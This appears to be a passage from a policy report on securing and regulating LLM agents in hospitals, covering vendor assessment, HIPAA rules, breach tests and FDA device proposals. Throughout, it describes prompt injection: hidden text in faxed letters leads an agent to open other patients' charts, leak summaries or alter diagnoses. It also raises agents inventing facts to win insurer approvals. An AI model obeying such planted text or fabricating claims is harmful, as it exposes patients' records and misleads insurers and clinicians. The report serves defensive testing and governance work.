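The Council recommends that the hospital list the possible attacks on each connection, then test the agent in a copy of its own systems. The third-party guide's table of duties assigns the list to the vendor, but the governance guide's table assigns it to the hospital's security team. The vendor and the hospital both have to take part, since the vendor knows how the agent works and the hospital knows which faxes, accounts and shared folders the agent will encounter.

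For the authorisation agent, testers could use invented patients and place hostile text in a faxed letter. They would count how often the agent opened another patient's chart, attached the wrong records or changed the diagnosis in the request. They should also try each forbidden action directly. For example, the agent's account should not be able to alter a medication list, whatever the model outputs.

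The Council requires human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and the hospital can't recall a record once an insurer has received it. A clerk should therefore approve each request before the agent sends it. At three minutes each, approving 40 requests a day takes two hours. The original business case should include this time, because a vendor's estimate of time saved may leave it out.

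Before launch, the hospital should also practise going back to the previous version and working without the agent. It can then start with one department and a few insurers.

### Monitoring after launch

The Council expects a hospital to track accuracy, staff corrections, unusual behaviour and changes in the data. It also warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so staff should check the agent's permissions after each one. For high-risk vendors, the Council recommends a performance review every six months and a full reassessment every year.

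Six months is too long to wait for signs of error when an agent sends 40 requests a day. The share of requests that insurers approve can also be a misleading measure, because an agent that exaggerated a patient's symptoms or invented a failed earlier treatment would probably win more approvals. The Council warns that hospitals may be liable for fraud if an AI system invents facts in a bill, and a false authorisation request could cause similar legal problems.

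Staff therefore need to compare the statements in a sample of requests with the chart. If they check 60 random requests a month and find no unsupported statements, the share of requests with unsupported statements could still be as high as about 5% (the 95% upper limit, calculated as for Doctronic's renewals).

Repeating red teaming after every major model update, as advised, could become expensive if the vendor updates often. The hospital could instead run a short set of attacks after each update and commission a full test once a year or when the agent gains a new tool. The short set should include any attack that has succeeded before.

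### When something goes wrong

The playbook template in the governance guide sorts AI incidents into six categories: model failure, deliberate manipulation, poisoned data, privacy breach, unauthorised action by an agent, and a compromised supplier. One example is an authorisation agent that changes the hospital's list of approved drugs without permission. The template puts a security leader in command and makes a senior clinician responsible for patient safety. It gives only headings for the response, such as containment and evidence, and each hospital has to write the steps.

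Suppose an update on Monday morning makes the agent attach the previous patient's notes to each request, and a clerk notices on Wednesday afternoon. The hospital's completed playbook might contain these steps:

1. Stop all submissions, revoke the agent's credentials, and save its logs, settings and model version before anyone repairs it.
2. List every request since the update, which could be as many as 120, and compare each attachment with the patient.
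3. Ask the insurers to delete the wrong records, and have the privacy officer decide which patients and authorities the law requires the hospital to notify.
4. Find the patients whose treatment is waiting for an answer, and send correct requests for the urgent ones by hand.
5. Restart the agent only after the vendor has found the cause and the agent has passed a test on requests from those three days.

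The clerk had approved the earlier requests, so reviewers should also ask why nobody noticed sooner. The approval screen might have shown the text of the request without the attachments.

While the agent is stopped, staff have to prepare the requests by hand, as with the heart clinic's letters. The Council warns that staff can lose the skill to do a task that software has taken over, and requires a test of the manual procedure at least once a year. Under the template, hospitals should also cover each of the six incident categories in an exercise every two years. A hospital that holds only one exercise a year would have to cover three categories in each.

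### Retirement

The Council advises hospitals to negotiate 12 to 18 months' notice before a vendor discontinues a product. The vendor may be unable to give that much notice if its agent depends on another company's model, because that company can withdraw the model sooner. The contract should therefore require the vendor to name a replacement model in advance, and the hospital should test the replacement before an emergency.

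To replace the agent, the hospital would run the old and new products on the same requests and compare the results. It would then transfer unfinished requests, export the logs it must keep, and delete the old agent's accounts and keys. The vendor should certify that it has destroyed the remaining data, any backups, and any model trained on the hospital's records. Deleting a database does not remove what a model has learned from it, which is another reason to forbid such training at the start.

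### The general standards behind the guides

The Council draws on several standards that were not written for hospitals. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations use it to assign responsibility, describe each system and its risks, test them and act on the results. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. NIST is revising it in 2026.

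OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of ten main risks for LLM applications and a separate one for agents. The Council's threat assessment covers each item on the LLM list. Under "excessive agency", for example, it advises that AI should recommend medication changes but not carry them out. The lists help testers avoid overlooking a type of attack, but they have no pass mark, and nobody checks whether a company has used them properly.

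ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct faults. An independent body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate. A hospital should check which products and offices the certificate covers. A valid certificate shows that the vendor has a process for managing risk, but the vendor's agent may still follow instructions hidden in a fax.

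In 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and foreign partners issued guidance that deals mainly with LLM agents. According to the American Hospital Association's *Agencies issue guidance on adopting agentic AI systems*, it covers threats, risks from the agents' own behaviour, and steps for designing, deploying and operating them safely. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies do not inspect hospitals for compliance.

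The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and training. The two organisations said more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. In May 2026 the Council still wrote that hospitals should expect accreditation requirements for AI in future. If the Joint Commission adds them, hospitals will have a much stronger reason to comply, because many depend on accreditation to receive payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

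The Coalition has also started a cybersecurity group, after hospital security chiefs asked for an effort specific to health care. Digital Health Insights reports that the group has nearly 100 participants.

| Document | Scope | Who checks | Agents | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's third-party guide | AI bought from vendors | Nobody outside the hospital | Separate threat assessment | Attack and clinical tests before use |
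| Council's governance guide | All AI in a health organisation | Nobody outside the hospital | Own chapter and controls | Yearly red teaming for high risk |
| NIST framework | AI in any industry | Nobody | No special rules | Organisation chooses its measures |
| OWASP lists | Security of LLM applications and agents | Nobody | Separate list | Risks to test, without a pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | No special rules | Organisation sets its own criteria |
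| CISA and NSA guidance | Mainly LLM agents | Nobody | Main subject | Advice on safe deployment |
| Joint Commission guidance | AI in health care | Nobody yet under the guidance itself; certification planned | General rules for AI | Local risk assessment and monitoring |

### Can a small hospital do all this?

The third-party guide has 69 questions for vendors. If carefully checking each answer takes 15 minutes, a hospital needs about 17 hours for each product, not including testing. Many small hospitals have no AI specialist to do this work and little bargaining power. The Council acknowledges that some vendors impose one-sided terms or refuse to sign a hospital's privacy agreement.

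The Council's governance guide scales the work to a hospital's size. A hospital with fewer than 200 beds can give the task to an existing committee and a part-time coordinator. The hospital starts with 15 essential questions, which would take less than four hours, and six priority contract clauses. It may rely on the vendor's red-team report and test only its own connections.

This helps, but the advice for small hospitals treats a hospital's size as a measure of its risk. The 15 essential questions do not mention prompt injection, which appears in an additional set for products of medium or higher risk. The Council's minimum controls for small hospitals include only the essential set, so our 150-bed hospital could follow the advice for its size and never ask whether a fax can redirect the agent. An attacker's letter works just as well in a small hospital, so the choice of questions should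 depend on the agent's risk.

The Council also expects hospitals to delay using high-risk systems, such as those for clinical diagnosis, until their governance reaches the fourth of five maturity levels, with regular audits and measured controls. A strict reading would also keep many small hospitals from using the authorisation agent. These hospitals can instead use a more limited version that reads only documents selected by a clerk and returns a draft without contacting the insurer, which needs fewer permissions and less monitoring.

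Small hospitals that want the same product could also pay for one independent test together and jointly negotiate the same contract clauses. Each would still have to check its own accounts and connections, because a product that is safe in one hospital may have too much access in another.

### Is a completed questionnaire evidence of security?

A vendor can answer every question truthfully and still sell an unsafe agent. For many of the questions, the vendor has to "describe" a control, such as its protection against prompt injection, but a description of a filter does not show how many attacks get past it. Vendors also have a reason to give favourable answers, and a hospital without specialists may be unable to spot a weak one.

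The Council partly agrees, warning that hospitals that rely only on standard questionnaires and security certificates may choose vendors whose systems later prove vulnerable or biased. It therefore adds tests in the hospital's own environment, audit rights and monitoring. A vendor's written answer can still expose an unsuitable product cheaply, and it gives the hospital a claim against the vendor if the answer proves false.

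The remaining weakness is that the Council recommends red teaming without setting a minimum number of attacks or an acceptable success rate. A vendor could try 20 attacks, see all of them fail and report that the agent passed. If the 20 were a random sample of one type of attack, the true success rate for that type could still be almost 14%. An attacker who adapts to the defences could succeed even more often.

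Hospitals can close much of this gap by asking vendors for test figures. A useful report would give the tested version, the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and successes, whether the testers could adapt their attacks, and who paid them. The hospital should then repeat some of the attacks itself on the version it will use. If the vendor will provide neither the figures nor a test account, the hospital should treat the agent as untested and give it no access to PHI.

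The governance guide contains no data on whether hospitals that follow it have fewer incidents. The Council could collect such data by asking members to report anonymously which controls they used and what went wrong. Until then, the evidence for the individual controls is better than the evidence for the programme as a whole, because experiments such as Kearns's have measured what some of them prevent.

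## The HIPAA Security Rule and its delayed revision

US hospitals must follow HIPAA, whereas the Council's guides are voluntary. HIPAA's Security Rule, the part most relevant to agents, is a set of federal regulations on protecting electronic PHI. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2003 and last revised it in 2013, so hospitals have to work out for themselves how its general duties apply to software that reads charts and acts on them.

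### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA applies to certain organisations, not to all health information. It binds covered entities, which are health plans, clearinghouses (companies that process billing data between providers and insurers) and health care providers that send standard electronic transactions such as insurance claims. It also binds their business associates. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), the proposed revision of the rule, puts the numbers at 822,600 covered establishments and about a million business associates.

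If a patient pastes a blood test result into a consumer chatbot, receiving it does not make the chatbot's developer subject to HIPAA. Other laws may apply. For example, HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces similar notification duties for vendors of personal health records. If a hospital offers the same chatbot to patients through its own website, the developer handles PHI for the hospital and HIPAA applies.

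### When an AI vendor is a business associate

eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the government's online copy of the current rule, covers any company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits electronic PHI on a covered entity's behalf. The vendor of the heart clinic's agent does this because the agent reads letters and charts. The model developer does it too, as the vendor's subcontractor, if the text goes to its servers. The clinic needs a contract with the vendor, and the vendor needs one with the developer. The clinic does not have to obtain any assurance from the developer itself, so it may not know which company runs the model unless it asks.

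A hospital that runs a downloadable model on its own server, like the one in Brussels, sends the developer no PHI, so the developer is not a business associate and the hospital alone is responsible for securing the model. The riskiest arrangement is informal use, such as a doctor pasting a chart into a personal chatbot account. The developer then receives PHI without a contract, and the hospital has probably made a disclosure that HIPAA forbids.

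### The duties in force

The Security Rule divides its detailed measures into "required" and "addressable" ones. An organisation may skip an addressable measure, such as encryption, if it documents why the measure is not reasonable in its setting and uses an equivalent where that is reasonable. It may also take its size, its costs and the likely risks into account. Six duties, all of them mandatory, bear directly on the heart clinic's agent:

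| Duty | What compliance could look like | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | List every source of text, tool and credential, and assess what a hostile letter could expose | Whether the analysis must include red teaming |
| Review of system activity | Check the agent's log regularly for refused calls and mismatched patients | How often, and how many entries |
| Periodic evaluation | Repeat the security tests after a new model version or tool | What to do about changes the vendor does not announce |
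| Access control | Give the agent a credential for the referred patient's chart only | Whether access to every chart in the clinic would be acceptable |
| Unique user identification | Give the agent its own account, and log the person it acts for | Whether an agent is a "user" |
| Audit controls | Record each chart opened and each message sent | Whether the log must hold prompts and tool calls |

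The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". An agent might count as an entity, but eCFR's *Technical safeguards* refers to "persons or software programs" when it limits access, which suggests that "entity" may mean an organisation and not a program. On that reading, the agent would not need its own identifier. A separate account is safer, though, because if the agent used Dr D's login, her identifier would no longer reliably show who had acted.

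The definition of a security incident is clearer. It covers attempted as well as successful unauthorised access, which is broader than many clinics may expect. When the hidden text in Ms A's letter led the agent to request Mr B's chart, the request was therefore an incident even though it was refused, and the clinic has to document it and its outcome. A vendor must report the incidents it becomes aware of, but reporting every attempt separately would be pointless for a large company. HHS cites testimony by the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, a health insurer, that intruders try to enter its systems every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 times a year. A vendor could report blocked attempts as a monthly total and successful ones immediately.

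The Security Rule offers little protection against ordinary clinical errors. It protects the integrity of data, meaning that nobody has altered or destroyed it without authorisation. An agent that uses a valid account to draft a dose of 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a dangerous mistake but has probably not violated this standard. A hospital could meet all six duties without ever measuring how often its agent is wrong.

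### Must the log hold prompts and tool calls?

The Security Rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic PHI, but it does not specify what a log entry must contain. An agent's tool call that opens a patient's chart counts as such activity, so a log that omits these calls would be hard to defend.

The case for keeping prompts is weaker, because a clinic could argue that the letter is material the agent received, not an activity, so recording the receipt of letter 5512 is enough. But the clinic has to examine activity as well as record it, and it cannot explain the request for Mr B's chart without the letter. The duty to manage risk also supports keeping prompts. Once the clinic identifies prompt injection as a threat in its risk analysis, it has to reduce that threat to a reasonable level, which is difficult if it cannot find the text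 that caused an incident.

The clinic can satisfy both readings by logging every tool call and keeping the original letter in the EHR.

### What the 2025 proposal would add

The department published its proposed revision on 6 January 2025. According to HHS's fact sheet, it would make nearly all the addressable measures mandatory, with limited exceptions. The proposed regulation does not mention AI, but several of its new duties would apply to agents:

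| Proposed duty | Effect on an agent | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Written inventory of technology assets, reviewed yearly and after changes | The hospital lists the agent's version, location and accountable person | No expiry date for the agent's access |
| Unique identifier for each user and each technology asset | The agent needs its own identity | The log need not name the person the agent acts for |
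| Real-time recording and monitoring of all activity | The log covers opening, copying and sending records | No explicit duty to keep prompts |
| Vulnerability scan at least every six months | Finds known flaws in the surrounding software | Scans of this kind do not test for prompt injection |
| Penetration test at least every 12 months | A qualified tester could attack the agent with hostile letters | The tester could also leave this out |
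| Multi-factor authentication | A stolen password is no longer enough to log in as a doctor | Applies to people logging in, not to an agent's later actions |
| Encryption of stored and transmitted PHI | Protects stolen disks and intercepted messages | A hijacked agent can still read what its credential allows |

The proposal would clarify that an agent is not a user, because it defines a user as a person and classifies software as a technology asset. Users and technology assets would both need identifiers, and a hospital would have to review the activity of both.

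Other provisions fit agents less well. A hospital would have to evaluate the security effects of a software update before making it, which it cannot do when a vendor changes a model without notice. It would also have to install an available patch for a critical flaw within 15 days. No patch removes prompt injection, so the hospital would have to use and document the exception for risks without a patch, and add other safeguards such as narrower credentials or human approval.

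The proposal would also require written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. Hospitals could not have restored Fable 5 during its outage in June 2026, so a hospital that classed its agent as critical would need a second model it had already tested.

In the preamble to the proposed revision, HHS says it would expect hospitals to list AI software in the inventory if the software handles electronic PHI or is trained on it. HHS also interprets the current rule as requiring a hospital's risk analysis to consider how much PHI an AI tool can access and who receives that data and the tool's output. It recommends NIST's AI framework as a resource for this analysis. It warns that models can reproduce personal details from their training data and that attackers use AI for phishing and malicious code, but it does not discuss prompt injection.

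### The department's case and the objections

HHS's main argument for the proposal is that breaches have become larger and more frequent. It reports that breaches affecting at least 500 people rose from 302 in 2018 to 626 in 2022, and that the number of people affected rose from 12 million to 42 million. It also argues that much of the proposal only spells out what the current rule already implies. For example, a hospital cannot analyse its risks properly without knowing which systems it has.

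The department estimates that the revision would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $6.8 billion a year spread evenly. The revision would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7–16%. That range depends on how many people breaches affect in a typical year. The department's figures imply that a breach costs about $500 per person affected, so the rule would have to protect about 13 million people a year. This is about 10% of the 133 million people affected in 2023, according to outside counts, but about 32% of the 42 million affected in 2022.

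Some of the cost estimates also look low for hospitals. The department estimates that the yearly audit of compliance with every standard in the rule would take an average of two hours. That average includes many small practices, and a hospital with several agents would need much longer.

Critics object most to the loss of flexibility. Mondaq's *HIPAA Security Rule Still on Track for Finalization* describes a shift towards rigid requirements that many organisations could find hard to meet, perhaps in less time than they would like. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) mentions opposition from a coalition of more than 100 health care organisations led by CHIME, an association of health IT executives. It also notes pressure in the other direction since the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a claims clearinghouse, which caused the largest breach of health data in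 US history.

Vendors of electronic health record systems object that parts of the proposal are too vague. Their trade group, the EHR Association, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal refers to prevailing encryption standards and authoritative password advice without naming any, so companies would have to guess what compliance means. The Association wants the department to name the voluntary practices of the federal 405(d) programme, but concedes that the programme has published nothing new since 2024.

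Both objections have some force. The proposal is strictest about encryption, scans and login checks, which address kinds of attack that predate LLM agents. It is vague about penetration tests, though a hospital using agents would most need to know whether those tests should include hostile documents. The requirements for separate identities and complete activity records would help with agents even if the department softened the rest.

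### A final rule in 2027 at the earliest

The department received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. A general freeze on new regulations halted the work on 20 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *HHS-OCR (Again) Delays Issuance Of Final HIPAA Privacy And Security Rules*. The department later planned a final rule for May 2026, then moved the date to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the government changed the proposal's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The law firm takes the new date as a sign that the department still intends to finish at least part of the revision, but cautions that such dates are only projections.

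The proposal was still pending in December 2026, and the 2013 version remains in force. If the department publishes a final rule in July 2027 and keeps the proposed timetable, hospitals will have 240 days to comply, until February or March 2028. The department could also change the requirements or, as the EHR Association wants, publish another proposal before issuing a final rule.

A hospital buying an agent has little reason to wait for the revised rule. Under the current rule, it can already give the agent its own account, list it in an inventory and include hostile letters in its security tests. It would be more sensible to delay expensive work on details that may change, such as the exact audit schedule.

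### The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the department published separate changes to HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs who may use and receive PHI. They leave the Security Rule, which governs how organisations protect PHI in electronic form, unchanged, although the National Law Review notes that some people have called them a "security" update. The changes take effect on 19 January 2027, and organisations must meet most of the requirements by 19 July.

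Covered entities will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, with one possible extension. They must send the records to a health app of the patient's choice if their systems can do so, and may not refuse on the grounds that HIPAA does not cover the app. The department decided against limiting this right to apps that meet particular privacy and security standards. The National Law Review explains that a hospital can still refuse to connect an app under separate rules on information blocking if the hospital has documented a security risk.

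Once the record reaches an app that the patient controls, the hospital is generally no longer responsible for that copy. The patient gains control over the record but loses HIPAA's protection for the copy. If the app contains an LLM agent, hidden text in an old letter could manipulate that agent, which may have access to the patient's email or calendar. The hospital would not see the attack in its logs.

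Wider access also makes it easier for impostors to obtain records. The new rule forbids unreasonable identity checks, such as requiring patients to appear in person when a remote check is practicable. Industry groups warned that this would increase fraud, particularly because a hospital may struggle to confirm that the patient authorised an app. Hospitals must still verify the identity of people they do not know, and may choose a suitable remote method. The time this takes counts towards the 15 days.

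The shorter deadline may lead hospitals to use agents for these requests. An agent could find and assemble the documents, but a conventional program or a clerk should confirm the patient's identity and the destination, because a persuasive message could mislead the agent. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that the department has approved using AI to sort patients' questions about a privacy notice if patients can also talk to a knowledgeable employee.

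### Does an injected instruction cause a breach?

A breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, the law presumes that a forbidden disclosure is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the information was compromised. It must consider at least four factors: what the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually obtained or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

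The heart clinic could apply this test to a hostile letter as follows:

| What the agent did | Security incident? | Breach that requires notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Requested Mr B's chart, but the software refused | Yes, as an attempt | No, because nobody obtained PHI |
| Opened Mr B's chart, but the software blocked the message | Yes | Presumed, but the clinic can probably rebut this if the log shows that the data went no further |
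| Sent Mr B's summary to the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Sent Mr B's summary to the wrong family doctor, who deleted it | Yes | Presumed, but the clinic may be able to rebut this |
| Changed Ms A's diagnosis and disclosed nothing | Yes, as an unauthorised change | Probably not |

The agent uses a valid credential and a permitted tool to send the summary to the attacker, who never logs in. The disclosure still violates the Privacy Rule, which does not permit the clinic to send a patient's record to a criminal. Encryption on the clinic's server would not help, because the agent sent readable text. If the agent attached the wrong record by mistake, the test would still be whether the Privacy Rule permits the disclosure.

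Breach notification concerns privacy, so it would probably not apply when an attack changes a diagnosis, even though that can harm a patient more than a leaked address. Most of the attacks that still worked after Kearns's redesign changed records in this way. A hospital therefore needs its own rule for telling patients and clinicians about a corrupted record.

The presumption makes good logs valuable. Suppose the agent's credential opens the charts of all 12,000 patients in the clinic, and the log does not record patient numbers. After an attack, the clinic could not show which charts the agent had sent, and it might have to notify all 12,000 people. If the log recorded patient numbers, the clinic could notify only Mr B. Limiting the credential to one patient per task might have prevented the attacker from obtaining any information about him.

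By law, a business associate must report a breach to the covered entity without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. The covered entity then has up to 60 days to notify patients, so a patient could wait about four months. The Council's sample contracts therefore set deadlines in hours.

At a conference in early September 2026, federal officials reported 338 large breaches so far that year, according to the National Law Review. Hacking or another IT incident accounted for 313 of them, and 236 of those involved data on a network server. At that pace, the year would end with about 500 large breaches, fewer than in 2022, but the count does not show how many people were affected. The officials also said that attackers were shifting from locking up hospitals' data to stealing it, which makes an agent with broad read access a more attractive target.

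These figures do not show how many breaches involved AI agents. Many agent errors would not appear among the large breaches, because a misdirected summary usually concerns one patient. In 2022, organisations reported nearly 64,000 smaller breaches, affecting about four people each on average. To learn how often agents cause such breaches, the department would have to ask organisations to record whether an agent sent the information.

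## Medical device rules for generative AI

HIPAA protects patients' information but does not require an AI product to give sound medical advice. Medical device law requires products that count as devices to be safe and effective. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this law and has authorised more than 1,500 devices that contain some form of AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them uses generative AI, which creates new text, images or other content. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, names one exception, UpDoc. The FDA cleared UpDoc, a product for following up with patients between visits, in December 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

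The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026, is the fullest account of how US regulators might treat these products. It includes 26 questions for the public. The paper is not binding, and the FDA calls it neither guidance nor a proposed policy. The agency also leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices appeared in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

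### Which software counts as a device

US law exempts several kinds of health software from device rules, including administrative programs, general wellness tools and programs that only store or display records. It also exempts clinical decision support that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information such as notes and test results, and must advise a health care professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, without relying mainly on the software.

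The FDA explained how it applies these conditions in final guidance issued in January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that independent review still separates exempt software from devices. The guidance also relaxed the FDA's approach to tools that give a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool for that reason alone if only one option is clinically appropriate.

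The heart clinic's agent could be exempt, because a cardiologist can compare each draft order with the referral letter. If the agent also interpreted heart tracings, it would probably be a device. The exemption requires that the cardiologist be able to check the advice, but not that anyone does so, and in Kenya more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes. Software that advises patients directly cannot use this exemption, though it may qualify for another. For example, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, told MedTech Dive that its AI wellness recommendations needed no submission to the FDA.

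The FDA does not currently oversee general chatbots. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer MedTech Dive interviewed, says many companies are limiting their products to uses that the device rules do not cover until the FDA clarifies its expectations. Exempt products do not have to meet the device rules on testing, cybersecurity and incident reports, so a hospital that buys one has to obtain those protections by contract.

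### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of independence. Software can inform without directing (a score for future heart risk), direct an action (a strong recommendation to seek emergency care), act under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously. Because potential harm also matters, the FDA considers autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

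Following these examples, three common products might be placed like this:

| Product | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Note summariser for doctors | Informs without directing | Usually limited, but serious if it omits an allergy |
| Triage assistant for patients | Directs an action | Severe if it tells someone with a heart attack to wait |
| Prescription renewal agent, each renewal approved by a doctor | Acts under supervision | Low for a hay fever spray, severe for a blood thinner |
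| The same agent without prior approval | Acts autonomously | The same, with less chance of stopping the error |

The summariser may be exempt from device law. If it is a device, its low position on the first axis could be misleading. The FDA is considering placing measurement functions higher on the harm axis because users often cannot check a measurement. A doctor who does not open the original notes has the same problem with a summary, because nothing in the text shows that the allergy is missing.

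For the triage assistant, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA wants to count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users need emergency care. An assistant that sends everyone to hospital misses nobody but causes 980 unnecessary visits. A second assistant sends 15 of the 20 to hospital, along with ten people who do not need emergency care. It is right in 98.5% of cases but misses five people who need emergency care. A company would therefore have to report both error rates.

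Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the assistant less directive in the FDA's view. A conversation can also begin with general information and end with an instruction, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole.

The prescription renewal agent has no single position on the axes. In Utah's pilot, it would move along the first axis when doctors stopped approving each renewal, even if the software stayed the same. It would make sense to rate each class of drug separately.

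Like the Health Sector Coordinating Council's risk score, the two axes leave out who can supply text to the model. The FDA covers prompt injection in its proposed tests, but a company would also need to consider it when deciding how much testing its product needs.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on 19 October, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The business federation fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It also opposes treating a product as riskier only because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. But patients are usually less able than doctors to notice a wrong answer, so the type of user still matters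 when nobody else sees the output.

Covington also points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each position would require, or how the positions relate to the three existing device classes (low, moderate and high risk).

### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI products, because a product that accepts free text has far too many possible inputs to test each one. The approach is similar to how doctors are assessed. They pass exams, work under supervision and face later reviews, but are not tested on every case they might meet.

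The sequence would begin with benchmarking, which means running large numbers of test cases outside patient care. The company would test the finished product as hospitals will use it, not the underlying model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, from which a company would choose those that fit its product. The last column applies them to the renewal agent:

| Group | Elements | Possible test |
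|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the task, admitting uncertainty | A patient on apixaban mentions bleeding in passing |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication | The dose depends on a kidney result that the agent must ask about |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers, performance in different groups of patients | The same request arrives in several wordings and dialects |
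| Agent skills | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, pausing before irreversible steps | The pharmacy record fails to load |

The element on staying within the task covers prompt injection. It also counts excessive refusal as a failure, which would expose a product that looks safe only because it withholds many answers.

The company would fix its methods, scoring and pass marks in advance. The judges, including any language models used as judges, would have to be independent of both the company and the model developer. Outside organisations might maintain the test cases or run parts of the assessment. Innolitics favours a common exam, which would let reviewers compare products. But models may have been trained on public test cases, so someone would have to keep part of the exam secret and renew it.

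*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Pass marks should follow from a product's design requirements, but the FDA does not explain how to write them for software whose answers vary. A prescription renewal agent that detects 95% of the cases needing a doctor might be acceptable for hay fever sprays but not for blood thinners. Someone has to decide how many missed cases are tolerable before a benchmark can show whether the agent passes.

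Clinical confirmation would then test the product in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

1. running the product on past patients' data
2. "shadow deployment", in which it processes live cases but nobody acts on its output
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. clinicians' judgement of the product's work on real cases
5. a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

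Shadow deployment would avoid one weakness of the Utah pilot, because doctors would make their own decisions without seeing the agent's recommendation. But the agent could not question real patients without affecting their care, so this method would not show whether the agent asks the right questions. Actors playing patients could test that, for example by denying any bleeding at first and mentioning it only when asked about bruises.

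Many outputs cannot be checked against a single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing them with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A product could match the median clinician while repeating common mistakes that a panel would notice. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, and it has asked how large the other studies should be.

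### Monitoring after sale

Under the proposed postmarket monitoring, the company would periodically rerun the benchmark against the original pass marks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift. Hospitals such as Stanford's already use similar methods. The proposal would add a fixed baseline by comparing later results with those from before the sale to see whether the product had become worse.

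For the renewal agent, the company might rerun a fixed set of test cases every week, have doctors review some renewals every month, and track changes in patients' ages and drugs. As at the heart clinic, the company would need both the test cases and the reviews to tell whether the model or the patients had changed.

The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could supervise the device, and recognises that these supervisors would need their own evaluation. Innolitics has proposed using one language model to grade outputs, a second to check the grader, and specialists to audit the grades. More than 95% of the grades must pass the specialists' audit. Agreement alone is too weak a test of an automated judge when errors are rare, so the specialists would also need to measure how many known errors the grader catches.

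### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device closely afterwards. Accepting more uncertainty would bring devices to market faster, and the FDA presents the discussion paper as part of the Trump administration's effort to do that for medical products.

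Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in easier approvals, argues strongly for relying more on monitoring after sale. It has suggested putting 10% of the effort before sale and 90% afterwards. A study before sale covers one version of a model in one group of patients, and a small company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring covers the versions and patients that appear later, and can find failures that nobody thought to test for.

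The main argument against the trade is that monitoring finds an error only after patients have been exposed to it. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's renewals contain a serious error. In a study of 3,000 cases before sale, reviewers who recognise every error would almost certainly find some. In a study of 300 cases, they would have about a 22% chance (0.995^300) of finding none. If the company then sold the agent and it made 10,000 renewals in the first month, about 50 would contain a serious error. Reviewers who checked 500 of those renewals at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error, but by then most of the 50 patients would have received the drug.

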